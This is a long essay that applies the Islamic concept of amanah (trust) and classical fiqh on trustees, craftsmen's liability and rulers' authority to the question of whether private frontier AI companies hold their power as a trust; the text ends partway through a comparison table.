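# Do Private AI Companies Hold Their Power as a Trust under Islamic Ethics?

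## What a trust is in Islam, and the question about AI companies

Amanah is the Arabic word for a trust, something that a person holds for another and must answer for. Muslims also use the word for the virtue of trustworthiness. Islamic law treats many people who control others' property as trustees, such as a neighbour who looks after someone's watch or a manager who trades with an investor's money. Islamic political writing takes a similar view of rulers, who have authority over people without owning them. Muslim scholars have recently begun to apply this vocabulary to artificial intelligence (AI), and some apply it to the people who run AI companies. Whether it fits, and what such companies would then owe and to whom, depends a good deal on which kind of trust one has in mind.

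### The law and its interpreters

Muslims believe that the Qur'an is the word of God, which the Prophet Muhammad received in Arabia in the early seventh century. A hadith is a report of something Muhammad said or did. These reports preserve his example, called the Sunnah, which ranks beside the Qur'an as a source of guidance.

Sharia is divine guidance. It covers worship and everyday dealings as well as criminal law, as Yaqeen Institute's *Sharia* explains. Fiqh is jurists' interpretation of that guidance. The University of London's *Can classical Islamic jurisprudential views change under Islamic law* (2018) describes every ruling of fiqh as one qualified jurist's human understanding of a divine source, which is why qualified jurists can disagree. Their disagreements led to different schools of law. Sunni Muslims accept four, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, according to the Pluralism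 Project's *Fiqh*, and the most prominent Shi'i school is the Ja'fari.

"Islamic law requires" is therefore usually shorthand for what jurists of one or more schools have concluded. There is no classical ruling on a subject as new as AI companies, but a jurist can argue from a settled case to the new one by qiyas, or legal analogy. The analogy works only if both cases share the feature that explains the original ruling, which jurists call the effective cause ('illa). In the textbook example, the Qur'an's prohibition of wine extends to other intoxicating drinks if wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, but not if the reason is something peculiar to grapes.

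### Three senses of amanah

*Conceptions of Trust in the Qur'an* points out that the word amanah covers relations between God and human beings as well as among people. Its widest sense comes from verse 33:72 of the Qur'an, in which God offers "the trust" to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They decline it out of fear, and humanity takes it on.

The verse does not define the trust, and early Muslims gave different answers about what it was. Ibn Kathir collects them in his *Tafsir*, a fourteenth-century commentary on the Qur'an. Reports attribute two answers to Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet: obedience, and the obligatory duties of religion. Qatadah, another early authority, added the punishments that the law prescribes. Zayd bin Aslam listed only prayer, fasting and ritual washing. Ibn Kathir finds these answers consistent because, in all of them, humanity accepted commands and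 prohibitions, with a reward for keeping them and a punishment for neglecting them.

The translator Yusuf Ali adds in his notes on the verse that a person holds something on trust only if he has the power to use it against the giver's wishes. A mountain has no will of its own, so it cannot betray anybody, and nobody can entrust it with anything. Trust therefore requires power, but it does not follow that all power is a trust, and Yusuf Ali does not claim that it is. Showing that a company holds its power as a trust takes a separate argument.

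In its second sense, amanah is a character trait. People knew Muhammad as al-Amin, the trustworthy one, before he became a prophet. In *Governance*, Ashraf-Khan and Hossain collect sayings in which he counts betrayal of a trust among the signs of a hypocrite and says that a person who fails in his trusts has no faith. Ibn Kathir relays a report from Hudhayfah, one of Muhammad's companions. Muhammad told him that trustworthiness first took root in the human heart, and that people then came to know it from the Qur'an and the Sunnah. He said it would one day leave the heart and only a trace would remain, like the blister from a hot coal, swollen and empty. People would go on buying and selling, and they would admire a man for his strength and cleverness when he had no faith at all. Because this kind of amanah is a quality of the heart, it is easier to look for in an executive than in a corporation.

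The third sense is a legal position. A person who lawfully holds another's property is a trustee (amin) and must compensate the owner for a loss only if he was at fault. The International Islamic University Malaysia (IIUM) hosts an English version of the Majalla, a civil code based on Hanafi law that the Ottoman Empire issued in the 1870s. Under the Majalla, a keeper who accidentally drops a watch and breaks it owes nothing, but he must pay if he treads on it. Such a position usually arises from a contract, but the Majalla's book on *Trust and Trusteeship* also recognises things that a person holds on trust without one.

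*Reconstructing Artificial Intelligence Ethics through Qur’anic Values of Ihsan and Amanah* gathers Qur'anic verses for use in AI ethics and sorts those on amanah into five themes. Four of them (human responsibility, the ban on betrayal, amanah as a trait of the faithful, and trust in transactions) fit the three senses above fairly well. The remaining theme, governance and leadership, matters most for an argument about companies with power over the public.

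A person can fail in one sense of trust without failing in another. Suppose a farmer agrees to look after a neighbour's savings and hides the cash in his stable, believing that no thief would look there, but a thief does. Nobody would call him treacherous, yet article 782 of the Majalla treats leaving cash in a stable as negligence, so he must repay the money. Suppose instead that he locks the cash in a good chest, intending to deny that he ever received it, and gives it back only because the neighbour arrives with witnesses. He owes nothing because he has returned the deposit, but he is not a trustworthy man, and Muslims believe that God knows what he had planned.

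### Answering to God and answering to a court

A judge can order the farmer to pay but cannot know what is in his mind, and an error or a clever speech may mislead the court. Muhammad said this of his own judgments, in a report that QuranX gives as *Sahih Bukhari / Hadith 6967*. He told people who brought disputes to him that he was only human and that one party might argue more persuasively than the other. Winning a case did not make the gain lawful before God. Muhammad said that a litigant who was awarded something that was rightfully his brother's should not take it, because he would be taking "a piece of Fire".

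The two kinds of answerability often go together. IslamQA, a website that publishes fatwas (jurists' answers to questions), gives the example of a keeper who stops feeding an animal without the owner's permission, and the animal dies. The keeper has sinned, and he also has to replace the animal. Replacing it is a liability (daman), a duty to make good a loss, which the owner can enforce. Repenting would not release him from that duty, and paying the owner would not by itself clear him of the sin.

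Hudhayfah's report, in Ibn Kathir's commentary, ends with him recalling how he used to trade. He once did not mind whom he dealt with, because a Muslim's religion would compel him to pay what he owed, and the Muslim official would compel a Christian or a Jew to pay. By the time Hudhayfah told the story, he dealt only with a few people he could name. Earlier, either conscience or enforcement had been enough security for him.

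### Stewardship and the verse on wealth

Khilafah, or stewardship, is the related idea that human beings hold the earth and its wealth on God's behalf. Its main text on property is verse 57:7, which tells believers to give from the wealth in which God has made them *mustakhlafin*. Muhammad Asad translates this word as "trustees" on Alim's page *Surah 57. Al-Hadid, Ayah 7*. His note explains that God owns everything and that people hold their possessions in trust from him, with only the right to use them and enjoy what they yield (usufruct).

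The Arabic allows another reading. In *Maarif ul Quran*, Usmani gives the word two meanings, "deputies" and "successors". Most commentators choose "deputies", meaning that wealth belongs to God and its holder may benefit from it but must follow God's rules in using it. A minority choose "successors". On this reading, present owners received their wealth from earlier ones and will soon pass it to others, so there is little point in clinging to it. Both readings give a reason to be generous, but only the majority reading makes the owner anything like a trustee. Even then, he answers to God. The verse commands giving but does not name a person who may inspect his accounts.

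The related noun khalifa has a more political history because it also means a caliph, the ruler of the Muslim community. In verse 2:30, God announces that he is placing a khalifa on earth. Liew, in *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah*, traces how commentators understood the verse. The earliest generally took the khalifa to be Adam and humankind, who succeeded the jinn or the angels on earth. Al-Tabari, who died in 923, used the vocabulary of the caliphate to explain the verse. From the twelfth century, commentators stressed that Adam was God's deputy and carried out God's commands, though the Andalusian Ibn Atiyah objected to the title. In the thirteenth century, al-Qurtubi read the verse as a basis for appointing a ruler whom people must obey.

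The idea that humanity's purpose is stewardship became prominent later. Madrasa Discourses' *Islamic Vicegerency* describes humanity's role in the world as a marginal question in medieval Muslim thought that became pressing when Muslim communities met modernity. This does not discredit the idea, but it limits what one can build on it. If every human being is a steward, including the owner of a market stall, then being a steward cannot by itself show that AI companies have special duties. Khalifa can also mean someone who governs, and an argument that moves from humanity in general to rulers, and then to a chief executive, has to say what the three have in common.

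### The question about AI companies

A frontier AI company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the most capable AI systems. Training uses very large amounts of data and computing power to adjust the many internal numbers of a computer model until it can do things like answer questions, write software or carry out tasks for a user. The company decides what its model will refuse to do, when to release it and who may use it. People use the model directly or through products that other businesses build on it. These companies are private in the sense that investors own them and no government runs them, even if their shares trade on a stock exchange. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, worry that generative AI, which produces text and images, is concentrating unprecedented power in a small number of profit-driven firms.

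The argument for treating that power as a trust can be short:

1. Rulers hold their power as a trust.
2. Whatever makes this true of rulers is also true of frontier AI companies.
3. Therefore frontier AI companies hold their power as a trust.

This argument is a reconstruction. AbuTaleb and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in fewer steps. They cite the hadith that everyone is a shepherd responsible for a flock, observe that AI tools can shape the minds and morals of billions, and conclude that the developers and executives behind those tools have become shepherds too. They offer reach as the common feature. That may be the right feature, but it needs an argument, and their own method requires one. One of their conditions for applying Islamic law to AI is to verify that a new case really falls under the old category. The second premise of the reconstruction applies that condition to companies.

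"What Islamic law requires of private trustees" sets out the older and more exact law of private property, and "Why rulers are said to hold office as a trust" then covers the first premise. The second premise needs more argument. A company is not a human being, so either a company must be able to be a trustee or the duty must fall on the people who run it ("Whether a company can be a trustee"). Rulers are also appointed, at least in theory, whereas the public never appointed OpenAI. The analogy fails if appointment is what makes a ruler a trustee, but it may hold if power over people is enough ("Whether power over people creates a trust without appointment"). *Amanah trust and Physician Patient Relationship in Islamic Medical Ethics* (Nabil, 2025) defines amanah as fulfilling responsibilities toward whoever grants the trust "or depends on it", which would include many people who appointed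 nobody. The remaining question is factual and concerns how much power the companies have ("Whether frontier AI companies have power of that kind").

A second argument for a similar conclusion starts from managers rather than rulers. Some Islamic economists already regard managers as trustees for everyone whose rights a firm puts at risk ("Managers as trustees for everyone a firm puts at risk"). Islamic banks have long used panels of jurists to check their business ("Sharia supervisory boards and what they show about oversight"). "Who answers when an AI system does harm" and "What giving account would require of an AI company" cover what the conclusion would require in practice.

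### A weak claim and a strong one

"AI companies hold their power as a trust" can mean two different things. The weaker claim is that the executives of these companies will answer to God for what they do with their power, as everyone will for theirs. Anyone who accepts the traditional reading of verse 33:72 already accepts this. The claim requires no comparison with rulers and no facts about AI, and it applies to executives of any religion, since the verse is about humanity as a whole. It is a serious matter for a believer, but it gives users, governments and the public no right to demand anything, and it gives an executive who does not share the belief no reason to change course.

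The strong claim is that AI companies owe duties that other people may enforce in this life. AbuTaleb and colleagues want companies held to a dual standard that they describe in Islamic jurisprudence, which combines responsibility before God with enforceable liability (*qada'*, an Arabic term for judgment by a court). Their precedent is medicine, where physicians were entrusted with people's well-being and were liable for foreseeable harm. They think developers of generative AI now occupy a comparable role. They also doubt that companies will restrain themselves voluntarily, and they cite Anthropic's retreat from its self-imposed safety limits as a sign that competition weakens restraint.

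The precedent of the physician supports only part of the strong claim. It shows that someone who causes harm through bad practice may have to pay compensation, but a person can owe compensation without being a trustee of the public. A trustee in the fuller sense also has to explain how he is using what he holds, even when nothing has gone wrong, to someone who has standing to ask. To establish that an AI company is this kind of trustee, one has to say who has that standing, what they may ask to see, and what happens if the company refuses.

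## What Islamic law requires of private trustees

The Qur'an gives its fullest instructions to people who control someone else's property when it discusses orphans. It does not set out a general law of trusts, but jurists built much of the later law on those instructions.

### The orphan's guardian

In seventh-century Arabia, a child whose father died might inherit property but be too young to manage it, and the relative who took charge could easily take some of it. Verse 4:2 of the Qur'an tells guardians to give orphans their property, not to swap bad things for good ones, and not to absorb the orphans' wealth into their own. Under verse 4:6, a guardian must test the children as they grow up and hand over their property once they have reached marriageable age and he finds sound judgment in them. He must not hurry to spend it before they can claim it. A rich guardian should take nothing for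 his work, while a poor one may take a fair amount. Verse 4:10 warns that people who wrongfully consume orphans' property are swallowing fire.

Verse 4:6 also tells the guardian to call witnesses when he hands over the property, and ends with the statement that God is sufficient to take account. So the guardian needs human witnesses even though he answers to God. The witnesses protect the orphan from a guardian who hands over too little, and an honest guardian from an orphan who later denies receiving anything.

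A child does not choose their guardian. The Majalla gives guardianship first to the father, then to whoever he appointed to act after his death, then to the paternal grandfather, and to the court if there is nobody else. Jurists call the guardian's authority wilaya, a word they also use for the authority of a governor or head of state.

Fadel (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in Classical Islamic Law Systems*, treats the rules on orphans as the model for all Islamic fiduciary law, which requires people to use a power for someone else's benefit. On his account, the earliest jurists extended these principles to agents, business partners, trust property and public officials. He says later jurists came to see a fiduciary duty wherever one person has effective control over another, a step discussed in "Why rulers are said to hold office as a trust".

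### Four other trustees

Four other trustees appear often in the law books. A depositary looks after someone's property, and an agent buys, sells or collects on someone's behalf. The managing partner in a mudaraba trades with another person's capital for a share of the profit. The administrator of a waqf, or endowment, manages property that its founder has set aside for a purpose such as a school or the relief of the poor.

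| Trustee | Who appoints | What the trustee holds | For whom | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan's guardian | The father, or failing him the grandfather or a judge | The child's property | The child | The child comes of age and shows sound judgment, or a judge removes the guardian |
| Depositary | The owner | The thing deposited | The owner | Either side cancels, at any time |
| Agent | The principal | Goods, money and the power to make contracts | The principal | The task is finished, the principal dismisses the agent, the agent resigns, or either dies |
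| Managing partner in a mudaraba | The investor | The capital | The investor, and himself once there is profit | The agreed term runs out, the investor gives notice of dismissal, or either dies or becomes insane |
| Waqf administrator | The founder, or failing him a judge | The endowed property and its income | The beneficiaries or purpose that the founder named | The administrator dies or resigns, or a judge removes him; the waqf goes on |

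A person can become a trustee informally. Under the Majalla, a man who leaves his things in front of a shopkeeper has made a deposit if the shopkeeper notices and keeps quiet. An innkeeper who points to a place for a traveller's horse has agreed to look after the horse. According to WikiShia, an encyclopedia of Shi'i Islam, someone who takes charge of a child's property to save it from ruin becomes a trustee without any agreement.

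Islamic law gives judges a larger role in guardianship and waqf than in ordinary commercial trusts. This is because small children and the future pupils of an endowed school cannot watch and dismiss a trustee, as an adult owner can with his agent.

### The hand of trust and the hand of liability

Jurists divide people who possess others' property into two groups. Someone with a "hand of trust" (*yad al-amana*) pays for a loss only if he was at fault, while someone with a "hand of liability" (*yad al-daman*) pays regardless of fault. For example, if lightning kills a horse, a depositary who was keeping it owes nothing, but a thief who had stolen it must compensate the owner.

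The hadith usually cited for the stricter rule makes whoever takes something responsible for it until they return it. The hadith site Amrayn lists its authentication status as unknown. WikiShia also cites the conduct of reasonable people and the consensus of scholars as grounds for the rule. It says the liability covers accidents and any benefit the property would have yielded, so someone who steals a horse also owes for its use.

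A person can have a hand of liability without having done anything wrong. Hegazy (2008), in *Islamic Liability (Ḍamān) as Practiced by Islamic Financial Institutions*, places sales and loans in this category because the risk of loss passes with possession. A borrower whose money burns still has to repay the loan. Agency and mudaraba fall under the hand of trust. Jurists sometimes disagree about how to classify a contract. If a neighbour borrows a mirror and accidentally drops it, the Hanafis treat him as a trustee and excuse him, while the Shafi'is and Hanbalis generally make him pay.

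The hand of trust and the hand of liability also differ in the burden of proof. Hegazy explains that the law presumes a trustee to be honest and competent, so the person who accuses him must prove fault. If a depositary swears that a deposit perished without his fault, the owner needs evidence to the contrary. The law makes no such presumption for a person with a hand of liability.

In private law, the status of trustee mainly protects honest people from having to pay for accidents. Without that protection, few would agree to keep a neighbour's jewellery. Under these rules, calling a powerful company a trustee would reduce its liability for accidents, although people who use the label probably mean to increase the company's burdens.

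Fault takes two forms, overstepping (*ta'addi*) and neglect (*taqsir*), and either can turn a hand of trust into a hand of liability. Under the Majalla, a depositary who spends money left with him and replaces it with his own must still pay if the replacement is later stolen through no fault of his. A depositary must also pay if he could have carried the goods out of a burning building but did not. A keeper who charges a fee must meet a higher standard and pay for any loss he could have avoided, including theft.

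Custom decides what counts as fault. Hegazy cites the Hanafi jurist al-Baghdadi, who says the managing partner in a mudaraba may sell on credit because merchants do, but only on terms that merchants usually accept. The partner may buy an animal to carry the goods but may only hire a ship, not buy one. Hegazy notes that this test can be stricter than asking what a reasonable person would do. A manager who invests sensibly in foreign shares may have to pay for the loss if managers in his community do not invest abroad. The test is harder to apply in a trade too new to have settled customs, which matters for harm that AI systems do (see "Who answers when an AI system does harm").

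### A mudaraba that loses 300,000

Suppose an investor gives a manager 1,000,000 to trade with, and they agree to split any profit equally. At the end, only 700,000 is left.

If the manager was careful and kept to the contract, the investor takes back 700,000 and bears the whole loss. The manager owes nothing but receives no payment for his work. The Majalla sets losses against any profit first, so the result would be the same if the venture made 100,000 in spring and lost 400,000 in autumn. It also invalidates any term that makes the manager share the loss. Shi'i law starts from the same rule. Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani's *Islamic Laws* places losses on the owner unless the manager exceeds the contract or is negligent. As Hegazy explains, the rule rests on the principle that gain goes with the risk of loss. The investor earns a profit without working because his capital is at stake.

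Suppose the contract allowed the manager to trade only in wheat, but he bought cotton and lost 300,000 when its price fell. He owes the investor that amount, so the investor gets back the full 1,000,000. According to Hegazy, the manager is liable for any loss during the breach, even one the breach did not cause. He would owe the same if the cotton had kept its price but a flood had ruined 300,000 worth of it. Under the Majalla, he would keep any profit from the cotton, because from the moment of breach he counts as someone trading with property he has wrongly taken. Not all jurists of other schools accept that result.

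In the third case, the manager deals with himself. He owns old stock worth 500,000 and buys it for the partnership at 800,000. The partnership now holds 200,000 in cash and 500,000 in stock, and the manager has gained the missing 300,000. The Majalla treats a purchase at a grossly inflated price as the manager's own, so he keeps the stock and returns the 800,000, and the investor loses nothing. If the stock had been worth 800,000 when he sold it and had lost 300,000 in value later, the price would have been fair. The purchase would still fail, because Hanafi law does not let an agent buy his own goods for his principal, and the manager would bear the fall in price.

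All this assumes the court knows what happened. In the second and third cases, the investor has to prove the breach, but the manager keeps the books. If the investor cannot prove it, he bears the 300,000 loss, as if the manager had been careful.

### The craftsmen

Early jurists faced the same difficulty with launderers, dyers and tailors. A launderer holds a customer's cloth lawfully and with consent, so he would ordinarily be a trustee. As a trustee, if he said that a thief took the cloth, the customer would have to prove otherwise. But the customer was not in the workshop, and a launderer who had sold the cloth would tell the same story.

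Early authorities responded by making craftsmen liable (*tadmin al-sunna'*). Thaqalayn's *Liability of Technician or Person with a Certain Skill* collects ten Shi'i reports from *al-Kafi*, a tenth-century hadith collection. In two of them, Ja'far al-Sadiq, the sixth Shi'i imam, says that Ali, the fourth caliph and first Shi'i imam, held craftsmen such as launderers and dyers liable as a precaution to protect people's goods. Ali made an exception for fire, drowning and other overwhelming events. When someone asked a later imam, al-Rida, whether launderers and jewellers were liable, he replied that people do not behave well unless they are held liable.

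The reports cover bad work and goods that disappear. In one, a man hired to mend a door split it by driving in a nail. He had clearly caused the damage, and Ali made him pay. When goods disappear, the reports shift the burden of proof to the worker. A launderer who says that a thief took a customer's cloth must produce evidence, and if he does, he owes nothing. He also owes nothing if the thief took everything he had, presumably because a man is unlikely to invent a burglary that ruined him.

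Carriers were treated similarly. In one report in Thaqalayn, a camel driver said that some skins of oil had burst on the road, and Ja'far al-Sadiq would not believe him without upright witnesses. In another, from Thaqalayn's *Liability of Carrier Animals and Owners of Ships*, a load went missing from goods that a man's father had sent to Syria. The imam asked the man whether he suspected the driver and, when he said no, told him not to make the driver pay. Ja'far al-Sadiq's father was likewise lenient with craftsmen he trusted. The stricter rule also did not apply to everyone who held customers' property. When a bathhouse keeper lost clothes that a customer had left with him, Ali did not hold him liable because he was only a trustee.

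The Sunni schools disagreed about how far to go with the "shared" worker, who serves the public rather than a single employer.

- Abu Hanifa, after whom the Hanafi school is named, made the shared worker pay for damage that his own work caused, but not for goods that disappeared without his fault. His two leading students, Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani, made him pay for disappearance too, unless the cause was something he could not have prevented, such as a general fire.
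- The Malikis made craftsmen who serve the public liable for goods in their workshops unless they could prove that the loss was not their fault.
- The stronger Shafi'i view requires fault. Al-Shafi'i's student al-Rabi' reported that his teacher privately held this view but did not announce it, because he was afraid of what bad craftsmen would do with it.
- The Hanbalis came close to Abu Hanifa. The worker pays for what his own work spoils, but not for a theft that he could not have prevented.

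Ibn Rushd (Averroes), the twelfth-century Andalusian jurist, thought that those who excused craftsmen from paying for lost property had the more regular legal argument, since they compared the craftsman to a depositary or an agent. He wrote that the other side relied only on public interest (maslaha) and the wish to close off a route to wrongdoing. Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century Maliki jurist, thought public interest was enough to make craftsmen pay, because people need them but cannot watch them at work. If craftsmen never had to pay, people would have to stop using them or keep losing property.

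Jurists on al-Shatibi's side changed a trustee's liability because customers could not prove fault, although no verse or hadith required the change. That precedent helps anyone who wants Islamic law to respond to businesses whose work outsiders cannot inspect. But the change only decided who pays when a customer's cloth is missing. It gave nobody a right to enter the workshop and ask how the launderer ran it, and it did nothing for people who had never left cloth there.

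### Modern banks and the same problem

Islamic banks have repeated the argument with larger sums. Mahmud al-Helw, a former chairman of Faisal Islamic Bank of Egypt, told Hegazy that many of the bank's mudaraba and partnership clients forged their accounts, reporting small profits or losses when their businesses were doing well, so the bank got little or nothing. Banks came to prefer sales on credit. In 1997 mudaraba made up only 5.45 percent of the financing at Dar al-Mal al-Islami, a large international group of Islamic banks.

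Trust-based finance had worked better at Mit Ghamr, an Egyptian town where Ahmad al-Najjar ran a savings bank in the early 1960s. The bank's branches were close to the farms and small businesses it financed, the staff knew the customers, and a cheat could expect his neighbours to shun him. Hegazy attributes the bank's very low default rate to these conditions. Mit Ghamr had the same lenient rule, but people there could see what a trustee was doing.

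Some banks now write contracts that make the manager prove he was not at fault, or that require him to provide security in advance. Jurists disagree about the security. Those who allow it generally limit it to losses from the manager's own breach, and Hegazy thinks they are relying on the old rule for craftsmen. Critics reply that investing is much riskier than guarding a customer's cloth, and that the craftsmen's rule is itself an exception without a basis in scripture or consensus, so it cannot serve as the settled case for a new analogy (qiyas). Hegazy's subject is banking, but the second objection would also apply to extending the craftsmen's rule to AI companies by qiyas. An argument directly from public interest would avoid that objection, but it would have to show that the public cannot protect itself in another way.

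In *Sharīʿah appraisal on the issue of imposing burden of proof*, Mohamed Naim, Long and colleagues (2016) side with the banks. They consider the stronger view to be that the manager should have to prove he complied with the contract, because people's wealth needs protection and greed has spread. They would also let a court count custom, suspicion and surrounding circumstances as evidence against him. Saudi Arabia's Civil Transactions Law addresses the problem at an earlier stage by obliging the manager to give the investor information and accounts.

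Banks apply this caution unevenly. In one of two contracts Hegazy compared, an Islamic institution managed other people's capital and was liable for losses only if it was at fault, which is the classical rule. In the other, a bank supplied the capital and could demand additional guarantees whenever it thought the existing ones insufficient. Hegazy tentatively suggests that institutions follow the classical rules more willingly when the rules favour them.

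### Duties and remedies

The five trustees have much the same duties. They must stay within the authority they received and look after the property as custom expects. They may not use it for themselves without permission, and they must keep it distinct from their own. The Majalla makes a depositary liable if he mixes someone's gold coins with his own so that nobody can tell them apart, though custom may allow the manager of a mudaraba to pool funds. Trustees must hand over the property when the trust ends or when an owner with the right to ask for it does so.

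A waqf administrator has an added difficulty because he must follow the lawful conditions of a founder who may have died centuries ago. He must also spend income on repairs before he pays beneficiaries, even if the founder did not say so, because a neglected property will eventually stop serving them. Modern statutes do not always state these duties. Syed Abdul Kader, Mohamad and Ali (2018), in *Examining the fiduciary duties of the waqf trustee*, found some fiduciary elements in Malaysian waqf law but little awareness of them, and a lack of even minimum guidelines.

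A private trustee must also be able to say where the property is. Under the Majalla, if a depositary dies without explaining what became of a deposit, and nobody can find it, his estate must pay its value. The same rule applies to a mudaraba manager who dies leaving the capital unaccounted for. Neither case requires proof of theft. However, the trustee owes this explanation only to the owner, not to the public.

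A trustee who breaches his duty must ordinarily return the property or replace it. If the same thing can be bought in the market, he replaces it in kind. Otherwise, he pays what it was worth when it was lost. If a depositary passed the property to someone else without permission and that person ruined it through carelessness, the owner may claim from either of them.

The other remedy is removal. An investor can dismiss the manager of a mudaraba without proving fault. Once the manager hears of the dismissal, he may not use the cash, but he may still sell the remaining goods for cash. A guardian is harder to remove. Hanafi jurists advised judges to wait for some sign of treachery rather than dismiss a guardian merely because the heirs complained.

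Al-Marghinani, a twelfth-century Hanafi jurist, considered a founder who makes himself the administrator of his own waqf and writes into the deed that no judge or sultan may remove him. Al-Marghinani held that a judge may still remove the founder if he proves untrustworthy, because the clause violates the law and is therefore void. The judge does this for the sake of the poor who depend on the waqf, just as he may remove a guardian for the sake of the children.

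## Why rulers are said to hold office as a trust

A judge can protect children by removing a dishonest guardian, but he also has power over people who did not choose him, and the ruler who appointed him has far more. Muslim writers have long called such public power a trust, though their reasons differ. The differences matter here because a company could resemble a ruler in one respect but not another.

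### The shepherd and Abu Dharr

Muhammad's best-known saying on the subject, reported by his companion Abdullah ibn Umar, appears in the two most respected Sunni hadith collections, those of al-Bukhari and Muslim. Muhammad told his listeners that each of them was a shepherd and was answerable for his flock. A ruler is a shepherd over the people, a man over his family, a woman over her husband's house and children, and a servant over his master's property, and each is answerable for what he or she looks after.

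The saying does not contain the word amanah, but al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century commentator on Muslim's collection, explains that "shepherd" here means an entrusted keeper who must look after the welfare of what is in his care.

The four people in the saying have little in common except that each looks after something that could come to harm. The ruler has authority over people, while the servant may only look after goods. A master appoints his servant, but children do not appoint their mother. Muhammad also did not say who would hold the four to account. A master can question his servant, but a ruler may have nobody above him except God. AbuTaleb and colleagues base their claim about AI developers on this saying, but it applies equally to a servant who looks after a storeroom.

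The saying about Abu Dharr applies the word amanah, or trust, specifically to public office. Abu Dharr, an early convert famous for his piety, asked Muhammad for a public post. In Muslim's collection, Muhammad tells him that he is weak and that the post is a trust, which will bring disgrace and regret on the Day of Resurrection except to someone who takes it rightfully and does what it requires of him. Abu Dharr's honesty was not in question, so good character is evidently not enough. Nor does the exception cover a man who seizes a governorship and runs it well, because he did not take it rightfully.

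In another version, Muhammad advises Abu Dharr not to take charge of even two people, and not to manage an orphan's property. Later jurists emphasized that pairing. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, went further and treated every public post as a trust, citing Quran 4:58–59 on delivering trusts and obeying those in authority.

### The ruler as an orphan's guardian

Umar, the second caliph, reportedly applied verse 4:6 to himself, saying that he treated public money as a guardian treats an orphan's property and took a fair amount only if he was in need. Al-Shafi'i, after whom the Shafi'i school is named, extended the comparison from public money to the subjects themselves, saying that a ruler stands to his subjects as a guardian stands to an orphan.

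Al-Suyuti, a fifteenth-century Egyptian jurist, cites both remarks as the source of the legal maxim that a ruler's acts towards his subjects depend on their benefit. This means that a ruler has no authority to do anything that does not serve his subjects. The maxim later became article 58 of the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code.

A murder victim's relatives may normally insist on execution, accept compensation or forgive the killer without it. If the victim has no surviving family, the ruler decides instead. He may choose execution or compensation, whichever serves the public better, but he may not forgive the killer without compensation, because he would be giving away something that is not his. For the same reason, a guardian may not give away a child's money. Al-Suyuti also applies the maxim to alms. A ruler who distributes them may not favour one poor person over another whose need is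 equal.

It is less clear how much further the comparison with a guardian extends. A guardian's authority lasts only until the orphan can manage alone. If the same were true of rulers, a ruler would have to check from time to time whether his subjects could manage alone, and resign if they could. Article 58 relies only on the guardian's standard of conduct, that whoever manages for others must do it for their benefit. A jurist can accept that standard and still regard subjects as competent adults.

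### The ruler as the community's agent

Mohammad Fadel, a law professor at the University of Toronto, thinks that Sunni public law rests on agency. In *Nature, Revelation and the State*, he starts by asking why anyone should obey a caliph if, as the thirteenth-century Shafi'i jurist Ibn Abd al-Salam held, no human being has by nature a better claim to obedience than any other. The Shi'a answered that God had designated an infallible imam. The Kharijites, an early breakaway group, wanted the most virtuous Muslim to rule and thought that the community had to depose him if he broke God's law. Sunnis, on Fadel's account, accepted a ruler of ordinary integrity and made him the community's agent. The community appoints the caliph to administer the law and its common affairs, and it can hold him to account through the law.

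Fadel's best evidence is a passage in which al-Kasani, a twelfth-century Hanafi jurist, explains what happens to judges when a caliph dies. If judges were the caliph's agents, their authority would end at his death, as any agent's does when his principal dies, and the courts would have to close. But judges stay in office because, al-Kasani explains, they act under the authority of the Muslims and for their interests, and the caliph who appointed them was only the Muslims' messenger. A living caliph can still dismiss a judge because the public has, in concept, authorised him to replace officials, since its welfare depends on his being able to do so.

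Agency limits a ruler, since an agent binds his principal only while he stays within his authority. The community cannot authorise an illegal act, so an official who commits one is acting as a private person. Fadel gives two examples:

- Ibn Qudama, a thirteenth-century Hanbali jurist, held that an official who knowingly executes an innocent person is liable to the victim's family, even if a superior ordered it.
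- Al-Sarakhsi, an eleventh-century Hanafi, considered a ruler who transfers public property to a private person in a way that harms the public. Any member of the public may challenge the transfer in court.

Under al-Sarakhsi's rule, a person can sue without having suffered any loss himself, whereas in the private law of trusts a depositary owes an explanation only to the owner.

Being an agent also gives a ruler power. Many jurists thought that price controls unlawfully interfered with merchants' property, while others allowed them when the public good required it. If a ruler imposes them under that condition, a merchant who thinks they are unlawful must still comply, because selling cheaply is not a sin.

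In a separate paper, Fadel argues that researchers have missed this body of law because they concentrated on how rulers were chosen, while many of the relevant rules appear in discussions of private law. He also finds a requirement that officials' decisions be publicly rational, which may be as close as the jurists came to saying that a ruler must give the public reasons for his decisions.

### How far the public is really a principal

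An ordinary principal picks his agent and may do without one, but Muslims have less choice about the caliph who acts as their agent. No individual Muslim may opt out of the arrangement, and the caliph may fight people who refuse to obey him. Either a group of electors selects him on everyone's behalf or the previous caliph names him. Malcolm Kerr, a political scientist whom Fadel quotes in *State and Sharia*, complained that the jurists never say precisely who the electors are or how anyone could establish that an election had gone wrong.

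Fadel (2018), in *Political Legitimacy, Democracy and Islamic Law*, argues that a government's conduct is legitimate if the people approve of it or "can reasonably be understood to approve", a test that does not require an actual election. The second condition makes a ruler who acts as the people's agent resemble a guardian, who also does what he thinks the child could reasonably want. Fadel nonetheless reaches a democratic conclusion, because a principal must be able to hold an agent to account and the public therefore needs an effective way to do so. He thinks elections suit the Sunni ideal best, and he also cites the Qur'an's praise of consultation.

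Kreutz (2025), in *Political Legitimacy and the “Public Good” in Islamic Jurisprudence*, disputes that conclusion. He accepts that some Sunni sources support a relation of accountability between ruler and ruled. But he argues that in most of the tradition, public benefit (maslaha) was an ethical concern of the ruler, and jurists worked out what it required. The public was the object of that concern but had no part in defining what counted as public benefit. Democracy also involves representation and direct participation, which he does not find in Fadel's sources.

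Kreutz's historical case is weaker than his conceptual one. His main example of a Shi'i treatment of public benefit is a book by al-Shatibi, who was a Maliki and therefore a Sunni. But he correctly identifies a gap in the argument: a rule that power must serve the public does not specify who decides what serves it, so a ruler who consults nobody and happens to choose well can still satisfy Article 58.

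### What each model lets people demand

Suppose a ruler leases a town's common pasture to a single merchant. If the private law of guardians and agents applied directly to the ruler, the townspeople's position would depend greatly on whether he was a guardian or an agent.

| Question | If the ruler is a guardian | If the ruler is an agent |
|---|---|---|
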